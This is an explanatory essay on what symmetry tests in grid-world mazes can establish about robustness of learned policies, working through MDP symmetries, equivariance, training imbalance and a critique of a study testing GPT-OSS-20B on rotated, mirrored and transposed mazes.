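# Robustness of Learned Policies Under Distribution Shift: What Symmetry Tests in Grid Worlds Can and Cannot Establish

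## Symmetries of a grid world and what a symmetry test compares

A grid world is a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time, usually from a start to a goal and around walls. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which agents learn through trial and reward, use grid worlds as test beds because a computer can work out the best move in every cell and a person can check it by eye. An agent that has learned to cross such mazes may still fail in mazes unlike those it practised on. In a symmetry test, a tester looks for this weakness by rotating or mirroring a maze, running the agent on both versions and comparing the results. If the agent does as well in the mirrored maze as in the original, how much does that show about its robustness?

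Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They found no significant difference and took this as a sign that task-relevant information drives the agent, rather than incidental properties of particular grids. Whether such an inference holds depends on which quantity showed no significant difference and on what the agent saw in training.

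### The grid world as a decision process

The usual model of a grid world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s and actions a, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), and a reward function r(s, a). The transition function gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a plain maze, the actions are up, down, left and right. The agent moves one cell in the chosen direction unless a wall blocks it, in which case it stays where it is. The reward might be 1 for stepping onto the goal and 0 otherwise.

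A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An episode is one run from the start until the agent reaches the goal or a step limit. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards weighted less.

A single maze is one MDP, but robustness concerns many mazes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) models this as a contextual MDP, in which a context stays fixed through each episode and may change between episodes. Here the context is the maze's layout, meaning the positions of the walls and the goal. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another. For convenience, we count the layout as part of the state, so s stands for "this cell in this maze".

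A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trains on and those it faces in testing or use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) traces every such shift to one or more of five sources: the distribution of initial states, the way a state produces an observation, the implementation of the policy, the transitions and the rewards. Replacing the training mazes with mirrored ones changes only the distribution of initial states, because the taxonomy counts the scene in which an episode begins as part of the initial state. A symmetry test therefore covers a small part of distribution shift, and Wibowo and colleagues warn that strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness under others.

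### What makes a transformation a symmetry

A symmetry g relabels states and actions, one to one, in such a way that for all s, a and s′

P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a) and r(gs, ga) = r(s, a).

In words: take the transformed action in the transformed state, and the outcome is the transformed outcome, with the same reward.

The definition goes back to work by Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts in the early 2000s. In the same period Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*, took up symmetry in the learning of single agents and of groups. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a square grid world that stays the same when one reflects it about its north-east to south-west diagonal and at the same time swaps north with east and south with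 west. Moving east from a cell on one side of the diagonal is then equivalent to moving north from its mirror cell. Ravindran wanted to save computation: merge the equivalent pairs, solve the smaller MDP and carry the solution back to the full one. A symmetry test puts the same fact to another use. The tester knows how the right answer on one grid relates to the right answer on another, and checks whether the policy respects that relation. (Software engineers know checks of this type as metamorphic testing.)

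The designer of a grid world can identify its symmetries directly from its rules. Finding symmetries in an arbitrary MDP is hard. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021), in *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes*, report that earlier work showed fully automatic discovery is as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure.

The equations hold only if everything that affects the outcome is transformed together. In an example from *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), the state records only the positions of the agent and the goal. If both are rotated by 90 degrees but the obstacle stays where it was, a move that used to be safe can run into it. Chang and colleagues define symmetry separately for each state-action pair, so it can hold across most of a room and fail only beside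 the obstacle. Including the layout in the state restores the symmetry everywhere, because the layout then rotates too. The dynamics must also be the same in every direction. If a step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and a step north with probability 0.8, as in an example from Ravindran's thesis, the diagonal reflection is only an approximate symmetry.

Ravindran proved that where the equations hold, equivalent pairs have equal optimal value: Q\*(gs, ga) = Q\*(s, a), where Q\*(s, a) is the highest expected return an agent can get after taking action a in state s. When the grid is rotated, the best action rotates with it and the highest expected return stays the same. The theorem is about optimal policies, so whether a learned policy behaves the same way has to be tested.

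### The eight symmetries on a small grid

A square has eight symmetries: four rotations, including the one that leaves everything in place, and four reflections. We can see how they act on a 3 × 3 maze with columns x = 1, 2, 3 from left to right and rows y = 1, 2, 3 from bottom to top. The start S is in the bottom left corner, the goal G is in the top right corner, and there are walls (#) in the centre and the top left corner.

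```
original      quarter turn      mirrored
              anticlockwise     left to right

#  .  G       G  .  .           G  .  #
.  #  .       .  #  .           .  #  .
S  .  .       #  .  S           .  .  S
```

In the original grid, the corner wall blocks the route up the left side, so the only shortest path is right, right, up, up. A quarter turn anticlockwise sends cell (x, y) to (4 − y, x). It also sends "right" to "up" and "up" to "left", so the shortest path becomes up, up, left, left. We can check the transition equation at the cell (1, 1). In the original grid, moving right from (1, 1) leads to (2, 1). In the rotated grid, the corresponding move is up from (3, 1) to (3, 2), which is where the rotation sends (2, 1).

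| Symmetry | Cell (x, y) goes to | "Right" becomes | "Up" becomes | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (x, y) | right | up | right, right, up, up |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | (4 − y, x) | up | left | up, up, left, left |
| Half turn | (4 − x, 4 − y) | left | down | left, left, down, down |
| Quarter turn clockwise | (y, 4 − x) | down | right | down, down, right, right |
| Mirror left to right | (4 − x, y) | left | up | left, left, up, up |
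| Mirror top to bottom | (x, 4 − y) | right | down | right, right, down, down |
| Reflection in the rising diagonal | (y, x) | up | right | up, up, right, right |
| Reflection in the falling diagonal | (4 − y, 4 − x) | down | left | down, down, left, left |

The reflection in the falling diagonal, from top left to bottom right, is what a programmer gets by transposing the grid as a matrix.

The rotated and mirrored grids in the drawing both have the start at the bottom right and the goal at the top left. But the correct first move is up in the rotated grid and left in the mirrored one, because the corner wall is in a different place in each. An agent that attends to the goal and ignores the walls can get both moves right only by luck.

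A grid's orbit is the set of all versions of it that the symmetries produce. This grid's orbit has eight members. Without the corner wall, the grid would be its own reflection in the rising diagonal, so its orbit would have only four. The grid would also have a second shortest path (up, up, right, right). Ties like this matter when testing whether a policy turns with the grid.

### Equal on average, equal on each grid, equivariant

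"The agent does as well on the transformed grids" can mean several things. Write J(π, m) for the expected performance of policy π in maze m, for instance its success rate over many episodes. The weakest claim is invariance on average: over a set of mazes, the mean of J(π, gm) equals the mean of J(π, m). Invariance grid by grid is stronger and asks for J(π, gm) = J(π, m) in every single maze. Equivariance, the strongest, concerns the actions themselves:

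π(ga | gs) = π(a | s) for every state s and action a.

Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) write the same condition in *MDP Homomorphic Networks* using a vector of action probabilities. Transforming the state must reorder the vector's entries without changing their values.

Equivariance implies the two weaker claims. The probability that a policy produces a particular episode from a given start is the product, over the episode's steps, of π(a | s) and P(s′ | s, a). If g is a symmetry of the task and the policy is equivariant, each of these factors equals its counterpart in the transformed maze. The transformed episode therefore has the same probability and earns the same rewards as the original. So expected performance is the same in each maze and its transformed version, and the averages are also equal.

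The converse implications do not hold. In a three-cell corridor with the start in the middle, an agent that always moves right reaches a goal at the right end but not one at the left end. Its success rate over these two corridors is one half. Mirroring both corridors reverses the result on each, so the paired differences, transformed minus original, are −1 and +1, but the success rate is still one half. No policy could produce unequal averages here, because mirroring only swaps the two corridors.

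A policy can solve every rotated or mirrored version of a grid in the minimum number of steps and still not be equivariant. An example is an agent that makes its horizontal moves before its vertical ones, on an empty two-by-two grid with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. It reaches the goal in two steps, the minimum, on this grid and all its rotated and mirrored versions. Reflecting the grid in the rising diagonal leaves the start and goal in place but swaps "right" and "up". An equivariant policy would therefore go up from the start as often as it goes right, but this agent always goes right. No deterministic policy that solves this grid can be equivariant, because an equivariant policy must choose between the two optimal moves with equal probability. Arghal and colleagues define their reference policy this way, giving equal probability to every optimal move.

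An agent can therefore violate equivariance without lowering its score. Equivariance doesn't make an agent good either, since one that picks each of the four directions with probability one quarter, wherever it stands, is exactly equivariant but useless.

The reported quantity therefore limits the claim a test can support. Comparing two mean success rates can support only invariance on average. Paired differences for each maze provide evidence about invariance on individual grids. Testing equivariance requires comparing the agent's choices in corresponding cells and deciding beforehand how to handle ties.

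### A symmetric task with lopsided training

A mirrored maze is the same problem as the original under the rules of the task, but a neural network receives it as a different array of numbers. If every training maze had its goal on the right, a maze with the goal on the left is also unlike anything the network received in training. The equations for P and r describe the task, not how often each maze appeared in training. Training is symmetric only if a maze and its transformed copies were equally likely to appear, that is, if p(m) = p(gm).

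Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, make this distinction for datasets in general. Functional symmetry breaking means that the correct answer does not transform along with the input. In distributional symmetry breaking it does, but some orientations are more common than others. For example, photographs show baseballs in any orientation, while coffee mugs tend to have the handle at the side. Upside-down mugs are rare, but the correct label for them is still "mug".

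They also propose measuring the imbalance by applying a random symmetry to each item in half of the dataset and training a classifier to tell that half from the unchanged half. With perfectly symmetric data, the classifier can do no better than 50%. If the data contain m of the r versions in each orbit, equally often, the best possible accuracy is 1 − m/(2r). For mazes with orbits of eight like the one above, a training set with the goal only in the right-hand column contains four versions, which gives 75%. A training set with the goal only in the top right corner contains two, which gives 87.5%.

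Before running any agent, the tester can use such a number to measure how much shift the symmetry test contains. At 50% there is no shift, so the transformed mazes are as familiar to the agent as the originals, and a pass shows no more than a pass on ordinary test data would.

Lopsided training can produce a lopsided policy even when the task is symmetric. Angelotti and colleagues illustrate this with the cart-pole task, in which an agent slides a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The physics is the same on both sides of the track, but if nearly all the recorded experience comes from the right half, the learned model may be good there and poor on the left, and presumably the policy would be too. This is an illustration rather than a measured result, but the mechanism is plausible and would carry over directly to mazes with the goal on the right.

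An agent may also meet only some of the symmetries in training and all of them in the test, as in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a robot arm has to reach a goal. During training, its shoulder sits at one of four positions, a quarter turn apart around the goal, and in the test it can sit anywhere on that circle. The grid-world equivalent would be an agent trained on all four rotations of each maze but never on a mirror image. Rotating its mazes would test very little, but mirroring them would be a real shift.

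Mirroring the maze is also different from mirroring the agent's view of it. Under a true mirror symmetry, the picture changes but the problem stays the same, because "left" still moves the agent left in the picture. Wibowo and colleagues describe a case where the view is mirrored instead. At first, an agent starts on the left in 70% of episodes and its camera is accurate. Then the share of left-hand starts drops to 30%, and the camera is mirrored at the same time. The camera still reports "left" in 70% of episodes, so the pictures alone don't reveal the change. It can be detected only when the agent moves and the picture shows it moving the opposite way. A policy could pass every symmetry test on its mazes and still fail in this case.

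### Why a policy may pass

An agent would get equal results on transformed mazes if it followed the task as hoped, finding the goal and the walls wherever they are and heading for the goal. It would also get equal results by heading for any other object that turns with the grid.

A pass may also come from the design of the network. Van der Pol and colleagues tie a network's weights together so that rotating its input must rotate its output to match. *Group Equivariant Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that policies with built-in symmetry carry over to transformed copies of their training environment. The design of an exactly equivariant network determines the result before training begins, so the test checks only whether the code implements that design correctly. Training on transformed copies of each maze, called data augmentation, can have a similar effect but does not guarantee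 it. Weltevrede and colleagues note that the network may become only approximately symmetric, or symmetric only on the kind of data it trained on.

An agent can also pass a symmetry test by performing equally badly on both copies of a maze. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy is likely to have a generalisation gap of zero, where the gap is the difference between an agent's return on its training contexts and on its test contexts. They add that a small gap can also arise because the test contexts happen to be easier. A symmetry test avoids this second problem because the best attainable return is the same on both copies, which is an advantage over comparing two unrelated sets of mazes. However, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time on each copy would still pass, so the success rates must be reported along with the difference between them.

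Finally, the comparison may miss a bias in the agent, either because there are too few episodes to tell a real difference from chance or because the tester has averaged the difference away. The agent that always moves right passes if the tester averages its results over the two corridors, but comparing a single run in one corridor with a single run in its mirror image exposes the bias.

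## A language model in rotated, mirrored and transposed mazes

Arghal and colleagues ran their test on GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. They did not train it to solve mazes. They drew each maze in text symbols, asked the model for one move, carried it out and showed the model the updated maze. The policy being tested is therefore whatever way of answering such prompts the model acquired in its general training.

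The study is part of Project Telos, which looks for ways to tell what goals an AI system pursues. The project's first post, *Modelling, Measuring, and Intervening on Goal-directed Behaviour in AI Systems* (2025), explained the reason for transforming the mazes. If an agent reaches the goal square in one maze but still walks to the goal's old position after the researchers transpose the maze, it was heading for a location where the goal happened to be.

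The same post, from October 2025, showed the move the model would choose in every cell of three 9 × 9 grids. In the first grid, the moves led to the goal by a shortest path. In the second, the moves in two neighbouring cells led to each other, so an agent following them would go back and forth forever. In the third, some moves ran into walls. The researchers asked whether biases might explain these mistakes, such as a directional preference that makes the model choose "up" too often regardless of the maze.

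### One move at a time

The mazes in the full study measure 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side and come in six obstacle densities, from 0 to 1. A maze at density 0 is an open room, while one at density 1 has no loops, so only one route joins any two cells. Arghal and colleagues generated ten random grids for each of the 30 combinations, 300 in all, and ran ten episodes on each.

At every step, the prompt shows the model the whole maze in its current state. `#` stands for a wall, `_` for an open cell, `A` for the agent and `G` for the goal, and the rows and columns are numbered. The instructions are to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and to answer with one of four directions. The prompt includes no record of earlier moves, so the model has no information about which cells the agent has already visited.

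The model writes out some reasoning before answering. Arghal and colleagues set the reasoning effort to "low" because the model otherwise failed to finish on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). They also left some randomness in its answers, so repeated episodes on the same grid can differ.

An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or has made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest path requires. The success rate is the share of episodes that reach the goal. The other main measure is per-action accuracy. For an episode of T moves it is

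accuracy = (number of moves that were optimal in the cell where the agent made them) / T,

and a grid's accuracy is the average over its episodes. A move is optimal if it starts a shortest path to the goal from the agent's current cell. An agent that has strayed can therefore still score points by taking the best way back.

Every mistake lowers accuracy, but the success rate falls only when mistakes push an episode past the step limit. In a grid, every step into a neighbouring cell changes the distance to the goal by exactly one, so a step in the wrong direction uses up two extra moves, the step itself and another to undo it. Bumping into a wall uses up one. If the shortest path is 12 moves long, the limit is 18, which leaves six spare moves. The agent can take three steps in the wrong direction and still reach the goal, in which case 15 of its 18 moves are optimal and its accuracy is 83%.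 A fourth would make the episode a failure. If its only mistakes are bumps, it can make six and still succeed, with 12 of 18 moves optimal and an accuracy of 67%.

Arghal and colleagues also measured how much the agent's moves varied and how far their distribution was from the optimal policy's. They estimated these distributions by counting moves over repeated episodes rather than using the model's token probabilities, because after reasoning the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer.

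### Four transformations and eight comparisons

For each grid, the researchers made one reflected version, one rotated by 90 degrees, one transposed and one with the start and goal swapped. They call these changes iso-difficulty transformations because all four preserve grid size, obstacle density and the length of the shortest path.

They then compared each grid with its transformed version using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test calculates the difference for each pair, drops the zeros, and ranks the rest by absolute size. It then compares the sum of the ranks of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. If a transformation has no systematic effect, the sums should be similar. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the observed one if positive and negative differences were equally likely. Researchers usually call a result significant when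 p is below 0.05.

The results for the 300 pairs were as follows. An effect size of 0 means that gains and losses balance, and 0.1 is small by a common convention.

| Transformation | Success rate: p | Success rate: effect size | Accuracy: p | Accuracy: effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.582 | 0.059 | 0.784 | 0.022 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.311 | 0.103 | 0.838 | 0.016 |
| Transposition | 0.949 | 0.006 | 0.602 | 0.042 |
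| Start and goal swapped | 0.391 | 0.085 | 0.179 | 0.109 |

None of the eight comparisons comes near significance, and Arghal and colleagues found no significant difference in their other metrics either. On their poster for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they concluded that the agent is sensitive to task-relevant structure rather than to visual or positional regularities of specific grids.

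These comparisons measure performance but don't check whether the agent makes corresponding moves in corresponding cells, which equivariance requires. The effect sizes are also hard to translate into practical terms, since they don't give the difference in percentage points. And a signed-rank test may miss a preference for one direction, because gains on grids that suit the preference can cancel losses on other grids.

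### Why passing is not trivial

For a person looking at a drawing, a rotated maze is hardly a new problem. A language model receives the maze as a single line of tokens in reading order, the first row from left to right, then the second row, and so on. Arghal and colleagues made sure that each cell takes up exactly one token. Here again is the 3 × 3 maze from the previous section, with its quarter turn anticlockwise:

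```
original      quarter turn
              anticlockwise

#  .  G       G  .  .
.  #  .       .  #  .
S  .  .       #  .  S
```

If we number the cells 1 to 9 in reading order, the shortest path visits cells 7, 8, 9, 6 and 3 in the original maze and cells 9, 6, 3, 2 and 1 in the rotated one. The first move leads to the next symbol in the text in the original maze, but to the symbol three places earlier in the rotated one.

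Vertical neighbours are farther apart in the text when the maze is larger. In a 15 × 15 grid, two cells side by side are still one place apart, but two cells one above the other are at least 15 places apart. Rotating the maze by 90 degrees or transposing it turns every horizontal pair of neighbours into a vertical pair, and vice versa. Reflection changes the text less because it only reverses the order of the cells within each row, or the order of the rows.

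Rotating a grid changes the order in which a language model reads its cells, which can greatly affect the model's performance even when the rotation makes no difference to a person. *The role of positional encodings in the ARC benchmark* (2025) tested this on ARC, a set of grid puzzles whose rules must be inferred from examples. The researchers generated horizontal versions of one puzzle and rotated them by 90 degrees to get vertical versions of equal difficulty. They then trained one copy of a small model, CodeT5+, on each kind. The model did considerably better on the horizontal puzzles, where the relevant cells were closer together in the text. Changing how the model encodes positions significantly improved its performance on the vertical puzzles. The experiment measured how easily a small model learns each orientation, so it does not predict how a larger, general model will perform.

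Other experiments changed the format of the input but not the problem. In *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* (2026), models had to transpose matrices. They did best with an image that kept rows and columns in place, less well with row-by-row text, and worst with an image of the same text in a disrupted layout. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of 5 × 5 mazes from a list of which cells connect to which, but only 34% from a visual grid. On 7 × 7 mazes, the figures were 80% and 16%.

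There is also evidence of directional preferences. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), language models had to keep track of a heading through a series of turns. They performed near chance, and their errors leaned towards frequent directions such as north and east. The researchers attribute this to habits of language rather than any tracking of geometry.

GPT-OSS-20B could easily have failed this test, because nothing in its design forces it to treat a maze and its rotated copy alike. About 87% of its moves on the original grids were optimal, so it did not pass by doing badly on both versions. If the model had depended heavily on neighbouring cells being close together in the text, rotation and transposition would have changed its results on individual grids, and a large enough effect would probably have shown up in the comparison.

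The row and column numbers in the prompt probably helped. The model can find the cell above by subtracting one from the row number, which is no harder than finding the cell to the left. Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, compared four ways of presenting a maze to language models and found that structured coordinate text was the easiest to navigate. Arghal and colleagues left other encodings of the grid to future work, so it is unknown whether the model would also pass without the numbers.

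A model can solve a maze and its mirror image without recognising that one mirrors the other. Producing a mirror image is a separate task, and older models were poor at it. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) asked models to reflect text grids. On the five smallest grids, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 6% of the time and Anthropic's Claude, with a medium amount of reasoning, 70%. On the five largest, every model scored 0%. GPT-OSS-20B therefore probably works out each transformed maze afresh rather than first turning it back.

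Arghal and colleagues generated their original grids for the study, so these were as new to the model as the transformed ones. The test therefore measures how sensitive the model is to the way a maze is presented, and provides little evidence about transfer from training layouts to new ones.

### Swapping the start and the goal

Reflection, rotation and transposition are symmetries in the sense of the previous section, but swapping the start and the goal is not. Arghal and colleagues state that applying a transformation to the optimal policy on the original grid gives the optimal policy on the transformed grid. This is true of the first three transformations but not of the swap, as a maze with a side branch shows.

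```
original                start and goal swapped

.  .  .  .  .           .  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .           .  #  #  #  .
S  .  .  #  G           G  .  .  #  S
```

The only route from start to goal runs up one side, along the top and down the other side. It takes eight moves in either direction. The two open cells in the bottom row form a dead end. The best move in each cell is:

```
original                start and goal swapped

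→  →  →  →  ↓           ↓  ←  ←  ←  ←
↑  #  #  #  ↓           ↓  #  #  #  ↑
↑  ←  ←  #  G           G  ←  ←  #  ↑
```

The arrows reverse on the straight stretches of the main route, but in the dead end they still point left, because the way out is the same wherever the goal is. If we made the new policy by swapping left with right and up with down in the old one, the agent would walk deeper into the dead end and stay there.

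No relabelling of cells and actions can turn one maze into the other. A symmetry preserves all transitions, so it also preserves the number of moves from each cell to the goal. The innermost cell of the dead end is ten moves from the goal in the original maze, but no cell is more than eight moves away after the swap.

The two mazes also differ in difficulty, although they have the same size, walls and path length. In the original, the agent has to choose between going up and going right at the first step. The goal and the dead end both lie to the right, so an agent that prefers moves towards the goal will go wrong immediately. After the swap, the agent can only go up from the start, and it cannot take a wrong turn before the goal except by turning back. Jiang and colleagues control the difficulty of their mazes through the number of decision points on the solution path, the density of dead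 ends, and the total length of the decoy branches relative to the solution. In our maze, the swap reduces the number of decision points from one to zero.

This changes how to read the last row of the results table. Under a true symmetry, an ideal agent performs equally well on both versions of every maze, so a clear difference on any grid suggests a cause in the agent. Under the swap, an imperfect agent may do better on one version because that version is easier. If the swap had produced a significant difference, the mazes could have caused it.

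The swap is still useful for the purpose the October post described. It moves the goal but leaves every wall in place, so it would expose an agent that keeps walking to the goal's old location. It should not count as evidence that the agent treats equivalent mazes alike, so three transformations remain for that test.

### What did change the agent's performance

GPT-OSS-20B was far from robust to other changes in the maze. Arghal and colleagues report the following accuracies, averaged over all densities for each size and over all sizes for each density.

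| Grid size | Accuracy | Obstacle density | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 66.6% |

Accuracy falls by nearly 19 percentage points from the smallest grids to the largest and by 33 points from open rooms to loop-free mazes. It also declines with distance from the goal, but when the researchers controlled for size and density, distance had a significant effect only in the two largest grid sizes.

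The share of optimal moves falls with density partly because of how it is measured. In an open room, two of the four moves are usually optimal, because the agent can close the horizontal or the vertical distance first, but in a loop-free maze only one is. A random mover would therefore score up to about 50% in an open room and about 25% in a loop-free maze. Still, 66.6% is low for an agent whose step limit is only 1.5 times the path length, and many episodes in the densest mazes presumably ended at that limit.

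An agent that steps towards the goal and ignores the walls shows how this contrast with the symmetry test can arise. Its preferred direction turns with the maze, so it does equally well on rotated and mirrored copies, provided that it is equally likely to choose either direction when two both lead closer. It performs perfectly in an open room and gets worse as walls are added. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* describes this kind of failure as the most common. Models ignored the walls, got close to the goal in a straight line and then became lost. GPT-OSS-20B must take some account of the walls to reach 66.6% in a loop-free maze, but the symmetry test doesn't measure how much.

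Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict what each maze cell contains from the numbers the model computes as it processes the prompt. The better type of classifier got about 70% of the cells right. It placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but it recovered the walls in less detail.

The researchers then treated the recovered map as the agent's picture of the maze and calculated the best moves on it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. The mistakes in the October post may therefore come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a preference for certain directions. However, the share drops to 37.4% at the highest density, where the agent makes the most mistakes, so the explanation is weakest there. Arghal and colleagues have published their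 recorded episodes, and counting the wrong moves in each direction would be a good first step toward testing whether the agent has such a preference.

Further experiments added a key to the maze. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch the key first. It succeeded in every episode, with an accuracy of 98.7%. In a second version, the researchers removed the door, so the key had no use. The agent picked it up anyway in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, but it still reached the goal 98.9% of the time.

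The third version had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of episodes. Its success rate was 71.4%, against 75.5% in the same maze without the key.

An agent with no preference between the paths would take each one half of the time, so the figure of 67.3% suggests that the key attracts the agent. But the researchers don't report how often the agent took the same path without the key. If it already favoured that side, for instance because it prefers one direction, the key explains only part of the excess over 50%. Placing the key on each path in turn, or mirroring the maze, would separate the two effects. The second version gives stronger evidence because the agent took a detour.

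Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, as it explains at some length that keys open doors. Whatever the cause, the key influences the agent in these versions even though it is irrelevant to the task. This fits poorly with the conclusion that task-relevant information drives the agent's behaviour. The symmetry test could not have revealed the problem even if its mazes had contained keys, because rotating, mirroring or transposing a maze moves the key along with everything else.

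The researchers also tried hiding most of the maze. The agent could see only cells within a radius of three, walls blocked its view, and cells it had already seen stayed visible. This time the prompt included a history of its moves. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already discovered, even at a higher reasoning effort. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, also backtracked needlessly and walked into known dead ends, although the researchers did not see it try to walk through walls. They had planned to rotate and mirror these mazes too but abandoned the setting, so the symmetry test result applies only to fully visible mazes. These observations come from reading individual runs, and the researchers reported no success rates for them.

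### Stronger models on similar grids

GPT-OSS-20B was a small model even when it came out, and it ran at its lowest reasoning setting. More capable models do much better on comparable mazes. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested a range of models on 100 mazes from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13, some of which had no solution. The models had to give a complete shortest path in one answer, or recognise that none existed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 of the mazes when given them as text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 from images alone.

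GPT-5.5 still had trouble with larger mazes. It answered four of ten 20 × 20 mazes correctly, and three of those four had no solution. Older models without extended reasoning failed on much smaller mazes. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B for a whole path at once, the success rates of all three had fallen to nearly zero by 10 × 10. Wrong choices at junctions accounted for 59% of the first errors, misreading of nearby cells for 39%, and a wrong overall direction for only 1%. If GPT-OSS-20B is similar, most of its mistakes concern walls and junctions, whose positions relative to each other stay the same when the maze is rotated.

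Rodríguez Salgado's account of how the models work gives some reason to expect the stronger ones to pass a symmetry test. He found from the reasoning that some models display that they first transcribe the image into a text grid and then try paths step by step, backing up when they hit a wall. This kind of search works in any orientation, as long as the transcription is correct and the model has enough tokens to finish. It could still favour certain directions, for example by always trying "right" first, which would matter when two paths are equally short or when the tokens run out.

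Rodríguez Salgado did not rotate or mirror the mazes, so his benchmark does not test this expectation. The closest it has is ten images that show the same maze structures in four colour schemes. GPT-5.5 solved all ten. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved four, which is too few to tell whether colour caused its failures.

In *MaRiO*, Redmond, Tito Cruz and colleagues (2026) considered symmetry in a different task, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that require a model to combine two or three agents' views of a scene from different positions. They reasoned that a model with a stable picture of the space should give the same answers under transformations that preserve symmetry. The best of 23 models on the benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, answered 55.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 73.2% for people. The researchers interpreted the pattern of scores across the tasks as a sign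 that current models rely more on cues tied to orientation than on robust geometric reasoning.

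## When comparing averages hides a directional bias

The signed-rank test that Arghal and colleagues used checks whether the gains and losses from a transformation balance. They will balance if the agent treats a maze and its mirror image alike. But they will also balance for any agent, even one with a strong preference for one direction, if the tester is as likely to generate a maze as its mirror image. Arghal and colleagues do not discuss this limit, but we can derive it in a few lines.

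### Why the differences must balance

Suppose a program generates maze m with probability p(m). This distribution is symmetric under a transformation g if p(gm) = p(m) for every m. A program that places the walls, the start and the goal uniformly at random has this property for all rotations and reflections. The agent's success rate in maze m is J(m), and the paired difference is D(m) = J(gm) − J(m).

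Reflection, transposition and the start-goal swap all undo themselves: applying g twice restores the original maze. Therefore

D(gm) = J(ggm) − J(gm) = J(m) − J(gm) = −D(m).

The program produces a maze and its mirror image equally often, so chance decides which one counts as the original. Swapping them changes the difference, copy minus original, from +d to −d, so the two values are equally likely for every d. That is the null hypothesis of the signed-rank test, and here it is true whatever the agent does.

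Measuring success over a few episodes adds noise but does not favor either version, provided that the tester runs both in the same way. The proof also works for any other score, such as the share of optimal moves, and does not require g to be a symmetry of the task. For example, swapping the start and the goal can make a maze easier, but if the distribution of mazes is symmetric under the swap, the harder version is as likely to be the original as the swapped one.

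At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test will report a significant difference in about 5% of such experiments. This false alarm rate is the same for biased and unbiased agents, and adding more mazes does not change it.

A maze returns to its original orientation only after four quarter turns, so the proof guarantees less. Turning all the mazes only reorders them, so the average of J(gm) still equals the average of J(m) and the mean difference is zero. But the individual differences need not be symmetric around zero. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when the goal lies to the right, 80% when it lies above, 70% when it lies to the left and 60% when it lies below. An anticlockwise turn moves goals from right to top, top to left, left to bottom and bottom to right. The success rate therefore falls by 10 percentage points on three quarters of the mazes and rises by 30 on the rest.

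The signed-rank test can sometimes detect this. With 300 mazes split evenly among the four directions and success rates measured exactly, the p-value would be about 0.045. But if the rates are 90% to the right, 50% to the left, and 70% above and below, half of the mazes lose 20 points and half gain 20, so the test misses the bias again.

### A biased agent that passes

Consider an agent that succeeds 90% of the time when the goal lies to the right of the start and 50% when it lies to the left. The tester generates 300 mazes with random placement. If we ignore mazes with the goal directly above or below the start, about 150 have the goal on each side.

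Mirroring a maze with the goal on the right lowers the agent's success rate from 90% to 50%, a difference of −40 percentage points. Mirroring a maze with the goal on the left gives a difference of +40 points. The average difference is zero, and the average success rate is 70% on both the originals and the mirrored copies. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time whether the goal is on the left or the right would get the same averages.

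The result changes if the original mazes favour one side. If the goal is on the right in 70% of them, the average difference is −16 points. If it is always on the right, the difference is −40 in every pair, and the test is very unlikely to miss the bias. The same happens when every episode starts in the top left corner, because the goal is then never to the left of the start in an original maze but often is in a mirrored one.

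A fixed corner does not solve the problem for every transformation, though. Transposing a grid leaves the top left corner where it is. If the walls and goals are symmetric under transposition, an agent that handles horizontal corridors better than vertical ones will still show no average difference.

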